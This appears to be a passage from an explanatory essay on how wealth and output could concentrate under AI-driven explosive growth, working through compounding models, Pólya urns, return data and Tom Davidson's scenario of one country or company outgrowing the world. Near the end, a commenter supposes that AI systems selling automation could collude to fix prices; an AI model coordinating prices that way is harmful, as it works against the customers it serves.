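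Owners like Bruno could push the return below what Anna needs. Albrecht's minimum of 3 to 5 percent applies to savers who would rather consume than wait for a lower return. He accepts that the minimum could fall if people became more patient as they grew richer. Bruno has no minimum, because he reinvests whatever he earns. If owners like him held most of the world's wealth and some fixed resource limited growth, they would keep adding machines after ordinary savers had stopped, and the return would keep falling towards zero. At a return of 2 percent, Anna's fortune would halve every 23 years if she kept spending 5 percent of it a year, while Bruno's would still grow.

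## When larger fortunes earn higher returns

So far, Anna and Bruno have earned the same return. If larger fortunes earn more per dollar, each dollar Anna spends leaves her with less money and also lowers the return on the money she has left. The gap between their growth rates then widens as she falls behind, and in some cases Bruno would own nearly everything by a definite date.

Let an owner's wealth W grow at the rate

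dW/dt = aW^(1+ε)

Dividing by W gives the return, aW^ε, so ε measures how strongly a fortune's size affects its return. If ε is 0.1, a fortune ten times as large earns a return 1.26 times as high, such as 12.6 percent instead of 10. If ε is 1, a fortune twice as large earns twice the return. A negative ε means larger fortunes earn lower returns, perhaps because their owners have already made their best investments.

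The equation looks awkward, but W^(−ε) changes by the same amount, −εa, every year. If the fortune starts at W₀ with a return of r₀, this gives

W = W₀(1 − εr₀t)^(−1/ε)

The worked examples in this section are original calculations from this equation unless a source is given.

### How the sign of ε decides the outcome

When ε is negative, two owners who save different fractions of their income end up with stable shares. Suppose Bruno saves everything and Anna saves a fraction s. Her W^(−ε) then grows by −εsa a year and his by −εa. After a long time their starting wealth hardly matters, so the ratio of these two quantities approaches s, and the odds approach

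A/B = s^(−1/ε)

If Anna saves 60 percent of her income and ε is −0.5, the odds settle at 0.6², or 0.36, which gives her 26 percent of their combined wealth. She ends up there even if she starts with ten times as much as Bruno. If ε is −0.1, so that larger fortunes earn only slightly lower returns, the odds settle at 0.6¹⁰ and her share is only 0.6 percent.

The shares are stable because Anna's smaller fortune earns a higher return, which eventually makes up for her spending. Her share still goes to zero if she spends a fixed percentage of her wealth, because her fortune stops growing once her return has fallen to her consumption rate, while Bruno's keeps growing slowly.

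With ε at zero, size makes no difference, and the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as before.

When ε is positive, the expression in brackets in the formula for W reaches zero at

T = 1/(εr₀)

and wealth becomes infinite on that date. Two owners with different fortunes or different spending have different dates. When the first owner's wealth becomes infinite, the other's is still finite, so the follower's share has fallen to zero. This is a finite-time takeover.

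### A takeover by year ten

Suppose ε is 1 and Anna and Bruno each start with $100 million and a return of 10 percent. Bruno reinvests everything, so his wealth diverges after 1/(1 × 0.1) = 10 years. Anna spends c = 3 percent of her wealth a year. The same substitution solves her equation, and with her wealth A measured in units of her starting fortune, it gives

A^(−ε) = r₀/c − (r₀/c − 1)e^(εct)

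| Year | Bruno's wealth | Bruno's return | Anna's wealth | Anna's return | Anna's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 percent | $100 million | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 5 | $200 million | 20 percent | $161 million | 16 percent | 45 percent |
| 8 | $500 million | 50 percent | $272 million | 27 percent | 35 percent |
| 9 | $1 billion | 100 percent | $361 million | 36 percent | 27 percent |
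| 9.9 | $10 billion | 1,000 percent | $518 million | 52 percent | 5 percent |

Anna would hardly notice the effect for the first five years. Her share in year 5 is 45 percent, and it would have been 46 percent if both had kept earning the same return. Most of her loss of share comes in the last two years, when her own wealth is growing faster than ever. At year 9.9 she is more than five times as rich as when she started. Her wealth would diverge too, but only after 11.9 years.

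Anna could fall behind Bruno in this way without spending anything. If she started with $99 million instead of $100 million and spent nothing, her wealth would become infinite after 10.1 years. She would have $9.9 billion on the day Bruno's wealth became infinite.

A large enough head start can also outweigh spending. If Anna saves 60 percent of her income, her starting return must be more than 1/0.6 times Bruno's for her to reach her date before he reaches his. With ε at 1, she needs a starting fortune about 1.67 times as large as Bruno's. With ε at 0.1, she needs one about 165 times as large, because size then has little effect on returns.

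A smaller ε also makes the date much later. With ε at 0.1 and a starting return of 10 percent, T is 100 years. Anna's share falls to a tenth after 50 years, when Bruno's fortune has grown about a thousandfold and his return has doubled to 20 percent. If returns did not depend on the size of a fortune, her share would take 73 years to fall that far.

The next table shows, for several values of ε, how long Anna's share takes to fall from 50 to 10 percent if she spends 3 percent of her wealth a year.

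| ε | Starting return of 10 percent | Starting return of 30 percent | Starting return of 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 100 years | 125 years | 143 years |
| 0 | 73 years | 73 years | 73 years |
| 0.1 | 50 years | 27 years | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 9.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 years |

If both owners earn the same return, the speed of the boom does not affect how fast an owner who spends a fixed percentage of her wealth falls behind. When ε is positive, the speed does matter, because a small difference in wealth leads to a difference in returns, and that difference has a larger effect when returns are higher.

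### Why growth stops before the date

Nobody's wealth can become infinite. The equation requires Bruno to earn 1,000 percent a year at year 9.9, and ten times that a month later. Even in Binder's fastest case, the economy grows only 100 to 200 percent a year. Bruno's wealth also can't outgrow the world economy for long, because once he owns most of it, his wealth grows at roughly the same rate as the economy.

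Wealth becomes infinite partly because returns compound continuously. *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis and a Non-linear Kesten Process* (Forbes and Grosskinsky, 2021) uses nearly the same equation but adds returns once a year. Wealth in that model is finite in every year, although it eventually grows faster than any exponential. The paper also mentions that in some data, returns stop rising with wealth over part of the range.

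A ceiling on returns keeps wealth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but Anna may still lose most of her share. Suppose nobody can earn more than 200 percent a year. In the example with ε at 1, Bruno reaches the ceiling after nine and a half years, and Anna's share falls to a tenth only about two months later than it would have without the ceiling. She reaches the ceiling after 11.4 years, when she holds about 2 percent of their combined wealth. From then on they earn the same return, and her share falls only because of her spending.

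If the ceiling is 100 percent, she reaches it after 10.9 years, when her share is 13 percent. Her share then takes almost another eleven years to fall to a tenth. How much she loses therefore depends on how much Bruno's fortune can multiply between when he reaches the highest available return and when she does.

### Luck and the Pólya urn

Real investors have good and bad years, and early luck could decide who gets the advantage of size. Mathematicians study this with an urn that holds balls of several colours. Each colour stands for an owner and each ball for a unit of wealth. New wealth arrives one ball at a time, and an owner who has k balls gets the next one with a probability proportional to F(k). In the original version, named after George Pólya, F(k) is k, so an owner with twice as much wealth as another is twice as likely to get the next unit.

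Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, set out what happens for other choices of F. If all owners have the same F, one of them eventually wins every further step exactly when the sum

1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite. For F(k) = k^β, this means β above 1. The exponent β plays the same part as 1 + ε in the equation for wealth, so the condition is again that ε is positive.

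The standard argument replaces the urn with a separate random clock for each owner. An owner with k units waits an average of 1/F(k) for the next one, so the sum of these waits is the average time to collect infinitely many units. If the sum is finite, every owner would collect infinitely many by some finite date, and the first to do so wins all the remaining draws. If growth is steady instead of random, the waiting times from the starting fortune onwards add up to 1/(εr₀), the same date as before.

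At β = 1 the sum is infinite and nobody takes over. Each owner's share settles at some positive level, which depends on luck in the early draws. When β is below 1, all the shares become equal, however unequal they were at the start.

F(k) can also grow faster than k but more slowly than k^β for every β above 1. One example is k times the logarithm of k, for which the sum is still infinite. One owner's share then approaches 100 percent, but the others keep winning new wealth forever. Gottfried and Grosskinsky call this weak monopoly, and they use "strong monopoly" for cases where the losers eventually stop winning.

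The urn model can represent differences in saving as a multiplier on F. When β = 1, the share of the owner with the largest multiplier always approaches 100 percent, as Bruno's does when both owners earn the same return. When β is above 1, any owner can win, but for large fortunes the winner is nearly always the one predicted by the equation without luck.

Luck therefore matters mainly when the owners start with nearly equal fortunes. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote a formula from earlier work for two owners with the same F. With β at 1.1 and about 10,000 units each, an owner who has 1.3 percent more than the other wins about 84 percent of the time, and an owner with twice that lead wins about 98 percent of the time.

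The losers can still become very rich. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, calculate that for large amounts x, the probability that a loser ends up with more than x is proportional to x^(1−β). An outcome a thousand times as large is a thousandth as likely if β is 2, but about half as likely if β is 1.1. When β is close to 1, so that size gives little advantage, a loser therefore has a fair chance of growing very large before the winner takes everything else.

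### How wages hold the process back

Wages can prevent a takeover even when larger fortunes earn more. In *Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2024) pay out a fixed part of each new unit of wealth as wages and give the rest to one owner, chosen by the urn. Suppose two owners get equal wages and have the same F(k) = k^β. If the part paid as wages is at least

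(β − 1)/β

their fortunes become equal in the long run, whoever is ahead at first. Below this threshold, one of them stays ahead permanently, although the other keeps a positive share thanks to wages and the returns on them. With β at 1.1 the threshold is 9 percent.

Labour's share here means the part of the growth in wealth that comes from saved wages. Gottfried and Grosskinsky estimate that it was between 20 and 27 percent in Germany from 2013 to 2019, well above the threshold for two equal owners. Under full automation it would probably fall far below that threshold. In Trammell's example, labour's share of income eventually drops to about 1 percent, and people would save only part of that. A small advantage of size that does limited harm today could therefore start to matter after full automation, even if ε stayed the same.

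### Do larger fortunes really earn more?

The best-known evidence for a positive ε comes from American university endowments. Piketty compared their average returns after inflation from 1980 to 2010. Endowments below $100 million earned 6.2 percent a year, those between $100 million and $500 million earned 7.1 percent, and those between $500 million and $1 billion earned 7.8 percent. Endowments above $1 billion earned 8.8 percent, and Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 percent. The calculations use the universities' own published data, according to Piketty's *Technical appendix of the book "Capital in the twenty-first century"* (2014).

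These figures imply an ε of about 0.08. For the two middle groups, typical sizes are perhaps $220 million and $710 million. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio of returns by the logarithm of the ratio of sizes gives

ε = ln(7.8/7.1) / ln(710/220) = 0.08

Comparing the three richest universities with the smallest endowments gives about the same, if their typical sizes are $20 billion and $50 million.

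But the larger endowments may take more risk. *Do The Rich Know Better?* finds the same strong effect of size on returns, but the effect becomes negligible or negative after an adjustment for risk. The adjustment uses the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe asset by how much returns vary. A higher return makes a fortune grow faster on average whether or not it is a reward for risk, so the adjustment doesn't make ε zero for the endowments. It does mean that a smaller owner might get the same return by taking the same risks. Anna's AI system could take them for her right away, if she could stand the losses in bad years.

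*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses Norwegian tax records, which cover people with ordinary fortunes as well as the rich. It finds that people at the 90th percentile of net worth earned an average return 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. But people at the 10th percentile owed about $32,000 more than they owned, so their returns mostly reflect the cost of debt. The gap therefore isn't much use for comparing two owners like Anna and Bruno.

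The figures for financial wealth alone are more useful. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, financial wealth rose from about $1,600 to $115,000 and the average return after inflation rose from −0.44 to 1.15 percent, so a tenfold larger sum earned about 0.85 percentage points more. The calculation used for the endowments doesn't work here because one of the returns is negative. Dividing the rise in returns by the average return on financial wealth, 1.1 percent, gives an ε of about 0.35. Dividing by the 3.8 percent that Norwegians earned on all their net worth gives about 0.1. The 0.35 figure is high mainly because most financial wealth sat in bank accounts that earned almost nothing.

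Risk explains only part of the Norwegian pattern. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues ranked people by their financial wealth in 2004 and followed their returns from 2005 to 2015, so that lucky investments in those years could not affect the ranking. Returns still rose with starting wealth after the researchers adjusted for how much each person's returns varied. Returns rose even on insured bank deposits, partly because banks pay higher rates on larger accounts.

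Some people also earn higher returns than others year after year for reasons unrelated to the size of their fortunes. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues find that these lasting personal differences have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and they attribute part of them to financial knowledge and talent for running a business. If Anna and Bruno have equally capable AI systems, most of that difference should disappear, but an advantage that comes purely from size would remain.

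Forbes and Grosskinsky fit the power law directly to British data. Household survey data alone give an ε of 0.19, but 0.075 fits both the survey and a list of billionaires. At 0.075, a household with £1 million earns about 3.7 percent a year and a billionaire about 6.2 percent. Gottfried and Grosskinsky get a similar figure for Germany, 0.068, by finding the β that would keep the country's actual wealth distribution stable. This evidence is weaker because they had to assume that 30 percent of new wealth comes from wages. A different assumed share would give a different β, and if none of the new wealth came from wages, β = 1 would fit perfectly.

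The advantage of a larger fortune may disappear among billionaires. *Who is in equilibrium?* (2024) finds a correlation of −0.07 between starting wealth and later returns for people on the *Forbes* list of billionaires between 1996 and 2015, which suggests an ε of about zero for this group. But anyone who falls below $1 billion drops off the list, so it probably omits some of the smaller billionaires' bad returns, which could hide a small advantage of size.

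An ε of 0.05 to 0.1 seems plausible for fortunes below a billion dollars today, but it may be too high for the largest ones.

### Would the advantage grow with returns?

All these estimates come from periods when capital earned a few percent a year. The power law assumes that the advantage of size is proportional to returns, so a fortune that earns 1.2 times the return of a smaller one today would also do so in a boom, earning, for example, 36 percent against 30. But the data would look much the same if larger fortunes earned a fixed number of percentage points more, such as the roughly 1.4 points for every tenfold difference in size that the endowment figures show.

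Suppose first that the advantage is proportional and ε is 0.075. If Anna spends 3 percent of her wealth a year and returns start at 10 percent, her share falls to a tenth after 55 years. This takes 32 years if returns start at 30 percent, and 12 years if they start at 100 percent. The last two figures are doubtful, because Bruno's fortune would grow nearly 40-million-fold in the 32 years and far more in the 12.

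If the advantage is instead 1.4 points for every tenfold difference, an owner's return is

r + b ln W

with b at about 0.006. The growth gap is then Anna's consumption rate plus b times the logarithm of Bruno's wealth divided by hers. The return r that they have in common cancels out, so her share takes about 60 years to fall to a tenth whatever it is. That is only 13 years less than if size made no difference. Bruno's wealth also never becomes infinite. This is the urn in which F(k) grows like k times the logarithm of k, so his share approaches 100 percent without ever getting there by a fixed date.

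Which version is right probably depends on where the advantage comes from. A large investor who pays a fee of 0.2 percent of assets instead of 1 percent gains about 0.8 percentage points a year. The gain would be about the same if the investments grew by 50 percent a year, so it would hardly matter under explosive growth. An investor who gets into the best companies earlier than others has an advantage that could matter a great deal, because those companies would grow faster in a boom.

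### Private and shared increasing returns

Returns could also rise with the size of the whole economy rather than of one person's fortune, as they do in *Data-Driven Automation*. But if Anna and Bruno hold the same assets, they both get the higher return, so it doesn't by itself change their shares.

Take the earlier example again, with ε at 1, a starting return of 10 percent and Anna spending 3 percent of her wealth, but let the return depend on their combined wealth:

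return = a(A + B)^ε

Both fortunes now become infinite at the same time, after 10.8 years. Their growth rates always differ by 3 percentage points a year, so Anna still has 42 percent of their combined wealth at the end. When each owner's return depended on that owner's own wealth, her share had fallen to zero by year 10. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from total wealth alone, because it grows faster and faster in both.

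An owner who spends a fraction of her income fares worse under shared increasing returns. If Anna spends 40 percent of her returns, the gap between her growth rate and that of an owner who reinvests everything widens as returns rise, and her share would go to zero as the fortunes grew without limit. This happens because her spending rises with her income, regardless of the size of her fortune.

The difference between private and shared returns matters for a common argument about AI and large companies. Human organisations tend to become slow and wasteful as they grow, which leaves room for smaller competitors. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, argues that companies run by AI would avoid this problem because an overloaded AI manager can copy itself. In this scenario, the fastest-growing conglomerate would put its profits into one market after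 another, buying or outspending the existing companies, until it owned everything worth owning.

Even if this is right, it describes returns that rise with a company's size. According to the essay, the final company would have many shareholders. If Anna bought shares in it at the same time and price as Bruno, each of her dollars would grow as fast as his, however small her holding. In the essay's account, the inequality arises at the start, when some people's AI systems happen to choose better investments than others.

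Small owners can also pool their money. A thousand people with $1 million each can set up a $1 billion fund that pays the same fees and makes the same investments as a billionaire. If forming the fund were free and it could buy anything that Bruno can buy, ε would be close to zero for individual owners, however much the fund's returns depended on its size. Today, funds charge fees, and rules and minimum investments keep small investors out of many private companies. AI systems could probably make a fund much cheaper to run, but private companies could still refuse its money.

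Pooling also doesn't give small owners the power that comes with a very large fortune. A reply to the LessWrong essay argues that people with many shares could exploit those with few by influencing laws, raising the price of something everyone needs, or using force. If Bruno could take wealth from Anna in these ways, ε would be positive for him even though they owned shares in the same company.

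## When one country or company outgrows the rest

If Anna can buy the same assets as Bruno, she earns the same rate of return however small her fortune is. But a country or company growing much faster than everyone else might keep its technology to itself and turn outside investors away. Anna would then lose share even if she spent nothing. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that the country with the best AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone.

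### A lead measured in years

Davidson supposes that AI can do all mental and physical work, which he calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A country can then turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth speeds up as its economy gets larger. In his example, a country that starts with output Y₀ produces

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k is the same for every country. This is the earlier equation for wealth with ε at 1, so the largest economy grows fastest and pulls away from the others.

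The leader could reach 99 percent even if growth did not accelerate without limit, as it does in the equation. Suppose one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's and both follow the same path. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the smaller country is about 14 years behind. It stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up, but the gap in output widens because output grows more in those 14 years. If output eventually doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times as large.

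Binder thinks an automated economy that reinvests half of its output would double every 20 months, a little faster than doubling every two years. But Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If growth stayed at 3 percent, the smaller country would keep its 40 percent of the two countries' combined output.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

The equation treats each country as if it grew only from its own resources. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share above half by negotiating trade with those countries one at a time. If it refused to trade, its share would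 shrink towards zero, so it could hardly demand terms that made the others fall behind.

Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, and that it might get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, the United States would have 72 percent of world output. The same rise would take China from 20 percent to two thirds. The United States and its allies together already have a majority, though only 50.5 percent by Davidson's figures.

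A majority that thin would give a bloc little advantage. At 3 percent growth, a bloc with 50.5 percent of output is only eight months ahead of the other 49.5 percent. For an eight-month lead to raise the bloc's share to 99 percent, output would eventually have to double about every five weeks. If growth instead reached a continuous 100 percent a year, the bloc would end up with 66 percent. (The worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is given.) Davidson thinks doubling within weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but that is far faster than Binder's fastest case. A bloc would therefore need a substantial lead in AI as well as a majority.

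Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its majority of world output, and with output doubling every year it would regain its earlier output in 19 months. He thinks the leader would more likely withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a trade deal that still let it pull ahead.

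This reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. A leader with 60 percent of world output would lose its majority if its own output fell by two-thirds and everyone else's fell by less than half. That could well happen to the United States, because many essential steps in making chips take place elsewhere.

### Whether followers could copy the leader

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. He points out that when OpenAI announced its early reasoning model o1, a single graph showing how it improved with more computing made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train another on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent this, a government would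 have to block sales that make its own companies richer.

Those sales would also be hard to give up. AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, manual workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. Production could therefore stay spread around the world even if the United States kept a large lead in AI.

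In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that copying would be too slow. He cited his 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, however fast technology advances. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster than normal, unaided German engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Kokotajlo explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had decided soon after the 2019 post that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed", but he still stood by the point about copying.

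Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too, and that copying a product should be easier than inventing it. The two then disagreed mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo estimated from *AI 2027* that a project six months behind might do research a hundred times more slowly than the leader. Davidson accepted that this could be too slow, but he expected followers to catch up once AI systems had used up the quick gains from improving their own software. If the industrial boom still had years left, they could recover much of the lost ground. Kokotajlo thought the leader might by then have more than half of the world's useful capital, or might have sabotaged its rivals.

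I find it hard to see how either could be confident about this, since it depends on how long two processes take, and nobody has observed them.

 

### Splitting off, and Davidson's verdict

If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds, only two of the original hundred would be left. Countries might foresee this and refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks they could still join if a shared ideology such as democracy held them together, or if AI helped them make binding promises never to split. This is less of a risk for a single country, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

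He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would need to produce more than half of world output and be willing to give up some income in the short run. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies, though a small group that had seized power might if obedient AI systems ran the government for it. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries, but he is unsure whether even that would take the leader past 90 percent of world output. Followers would also catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless the leader had already claimed the resources of space.

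The leader in AI might not lead in industry. In the January 2026 Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still build factories faster than the winner.

### A company with a trillion dollars

Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would next need more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. He puts the world's capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly output, so the company could not simply buy it. But suppose it acquired $1 trillion of machines that could build more machines, and these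 doubled every month for nine months:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Davidson himself estimates that capital would take roughly a year to double soon after AGI. Getting from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, so the company's lead would have to last about 8.6 years instead of nine months, and longer if the rest of the world kept growing. The table also includes a doubling time of four months, Binder's fastest estimate.

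| Company's capital doubles every | Lead needed if the rest of the world stands still | If the rest grows 3 percent a year | If the rest doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 8.6 months | 8.7 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
| Year | 8.6 years | 9 years | 17 years |

Davidson wrote in the comments that recent leads in AI have been about three months, which is too short for any row of the table.

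He later added a note to the post that makes the scenario more plausible. The company's AI would keep improving after it first reached AGI, so he now thinks the doubling time that matters is the one at the end of that rapid improvement, when the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots. Rivals would catch up in AI only after that point. If the rivals still had more physical capital by then, they would build more machines, learn more from building them, and stay ahead.

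Capital could also double faster and faster. One commenter pointed out that an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough for the nine-month scenario if the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital. With the same acceleration, a company that started with Davidson's doubling time of one year would need a lead of 3.7 years instead of 8.6.

In the same discussion, Davidson described what he thought might be the most plausible version, in which a company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at one month and shortens. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, only 4 percent of the $400 trillion everyone else owned. If growth accelerated as the commenter suggested, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. But its capital would then be doubling every two or three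 days, which is hard to believe if that capital includes mines and power stations. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

The company would also need others to cooperate. Davidson argued that ASML could hold out for a large part of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with a rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that the company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch, though Davidson thought going around ASML would take many months. Governments are a more serious obstacle. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to end up controlling the world, because the company's own government is far stronger at the start and can take it over. Other countries could oppose a government project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

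### What exclusion costs Anna

If Bruno can invest in the leader's economy and Anna can't, the gap between their growth rates is

(Bruno's return − Anna's return) + Anna's consumption rate

Being shut out therefore shrinks Anna's share faster than consumption does whenever it lowers her annual return by more than the percentage of her wealth she spends each year. Suppose Bruno earns 30 percent a year inside the leading economy and Anna earns 5 percent outside it. If she spends nothing, her share of their combined wealth still falls from 50 to 10 percent in 8.8 years. If she spends 5 percent of her wealth a year, the fall takes 7.3 years, so giving up all consumption would delay it by only a year and a half. If she had the same access as Bruno and still spent 5 percent a year, it would take 44 years.

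Even a short exclusion can do lasting damage. If returns are a continuous 100 percent a year and Anna's money stands still for six months before she can invest, she has 61 cents for every dollar of Bruno's, the same as after ten years of spending 5 percent a year. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. At that rate, a two-year delay would set Anna back as much as 28 years of spending 5 percent a year. She would not recover the loss after gaining access, because her money would grow no faster than Bruno's.

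A country can also exclude itself from explosive growth. Binder expects that if the United States gave up automated production and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. A people who preferred to keep human workers might accept this, but they would lose far more ground than they would through any ordinary consumption. If their economy did not grow for ten years while others doubled every year, it would shrink about a thousandfold relative to the rest.

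Countries that start out poor would have trouble catching up, because full automation ends the rapid growth that came from giving their workers more equipment. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it starts with. This is milder than Davidson's scenario, in which the followers' share keeps falling. Natural resources would help some countries, but they receive only about 5 percent of world income today, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

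Private owners have more ways than countries do to share in the leader's growth. If Anna lived in Germany but owned part of the leading American AI company, she could keep up with Bruno as long as the company and the US government respected her shares. If she owned a German factory instead, her position would depend on how many companies sold the AI that ran it. Davidson expects a monopolist to take most of the gains, while competition between AI companies could leave most of the gains with Anna. One commenter doubted that this competition would last, because there would be few sellers and their AI systems would be good at coordinating prices.

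The German government could tax the factory no matter who owned it. Davidson suggested this could leave a good part of world income with governments outside the United States. Kokotajlo was less hopeful and compared the arrangement to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies. He also doubted that money would be worth much to outsiders if the leader refused to sell them its best technology.

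A state that lost nearly all its share could still keep its independence if it had nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes the case for deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but thought a large enough economic lead would eventually produce the technology to disable an opponent's nuclear weapons.

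## The Great Divergence as a measured precedent

Davidson's scenario has a slower precedent. In 1820 China produced about a third of the world's output. By 1950 it produced less than a twentieth, although its economy was slightly larger than in 1820. Economic historians call this the Great Divergence, because Western Europe and the countries Europeans had settled, especially the United States, pulled away from Asia as they industrialised.

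The best-known figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, who spent decades estimating the output of countries that had kept no national accounts. The shares in the table are from Maddison (2003), *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, which values output in 1990 dollars and adjusts for price differences between countries. The last two columns and the other worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is given.

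| Share of world output, percent | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | Growth per year, 1820–1950 | Growth minus that of the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 0.04 percent | −1.8 points |
| India | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 percent | −1.1 points |
| Western Europe | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 | 1.7 percent | +0.1 points |
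| Britain (also in Western Europe) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 1.7 percent | +0.2 points |
| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 percent | +2.3 points |

Britain industrialised first but never produced as much as a tenth of world output. Western Europe increased its share until 1870, kept it steady until 1913 and then lost much of the gain during the two world wars. The United States increased its share by far the most.

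### A gap of less than 2 percent a year

China's fall looks dramatic, but the growth gap behind it was small. China's output was 0.490 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 0.047 times in 1950. The log-odds formula gives

ln(0.490/0.0471)/130 = 2.34/130 = 0.018

or 1.8 percent a year. People often describe the fall as one from 33 to 5 percent between 1820 and 1952, which gives 1.7 percent.

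The gap was also steady, averaging 1.7 percent a year from 1820 to 1870 and from 1870 to 1913, and 1.9 percent from 1913 to 1950, even though China went through a huge civil war, the end of its monarchy and a Japanese invasion. But China's share was close to its peak in 1820. From 1700 to 1820, its economy grew by about 0.8 percent a year, faster than Western Europe's, and its share rose by half. Over the whole period from 1700 to 1950, the gap averaged only 0.7 percent a year.

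A loss of 2.34 in the log odds is slightly more than a fall from 50 to 10 percent. If Anna spends 5 percent of her wealth a year, she loses that much ground to Bruno in 47 years, nearly three times as fast as China lost it to the rest of the world. The same loss would take 23 years at a gap of 10 percent, just under eight years at 30 percent, and two years and four months at 100 percent.

### What caused the gap

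A country's output is its population times its income per head, so the gap can be split into a part from each. Slower population growth accounted for about 0.6 of China's 1.8 points, rising income per head in the rest of the world for 1.0, and a fall in China's own income per head, from $600 to $439, for 0.2.

Population also explains China's earlier rise. Between 1700 and 1820, China's population nearly tripled, from 138 million to 381 million, while its income per head did not change in Maddison's figures. Before industrialisation, the countries that could feed the most people had the largest economies. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* explains that mechanised production then changed this relationship. But population still accounts for more than 60 percent of the United States' gain on the rest of the world between 1820 and 1950.

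The growth in income per head came mainly from new technology, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). It is harder to say why China and India did not adopt that technology sooner. Maddison discusses several explanations for China, including the historian Joseph Needham's view that it fell behind because it had no equivalent of Europe's scientific revolution. Maddison himself points to political decisions. China turned away from international trade in the fifteenth century, and its last dynasty banned settlement in Manchuria, where there was land to spare. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* (2000) made the term famous, puts more weight on luck. In his view, Europe escaped limits on energy and land that constrained both regions, partly because it could import food and raw materials from overseas.

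Nobody can divide the remaining gap neatly between technology and institutions, because institutions affect how quickly a country adopts new technology. The effect of colonial rule is also hard to separate out. The columnist Aiyar notes that Britain took enormous sums out of India that could have made Indians much richer if invested there, but he thinks India's share fell mainly because Western incomes soared. Indian income per head rose slightly, from $533 in 1820 to $619 in 1950.

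A simple calculation supports him on the transfers. If they took 2 percent of India's income every year, and Indians would otherwise have invested all of it at a 10 percent return, India's economy would have grown about 0.2 points a year faster without them, compared with a gap of 1.1 points. But this leaves out any other harm from colonial rule, such as through trade policy or neglect of education.

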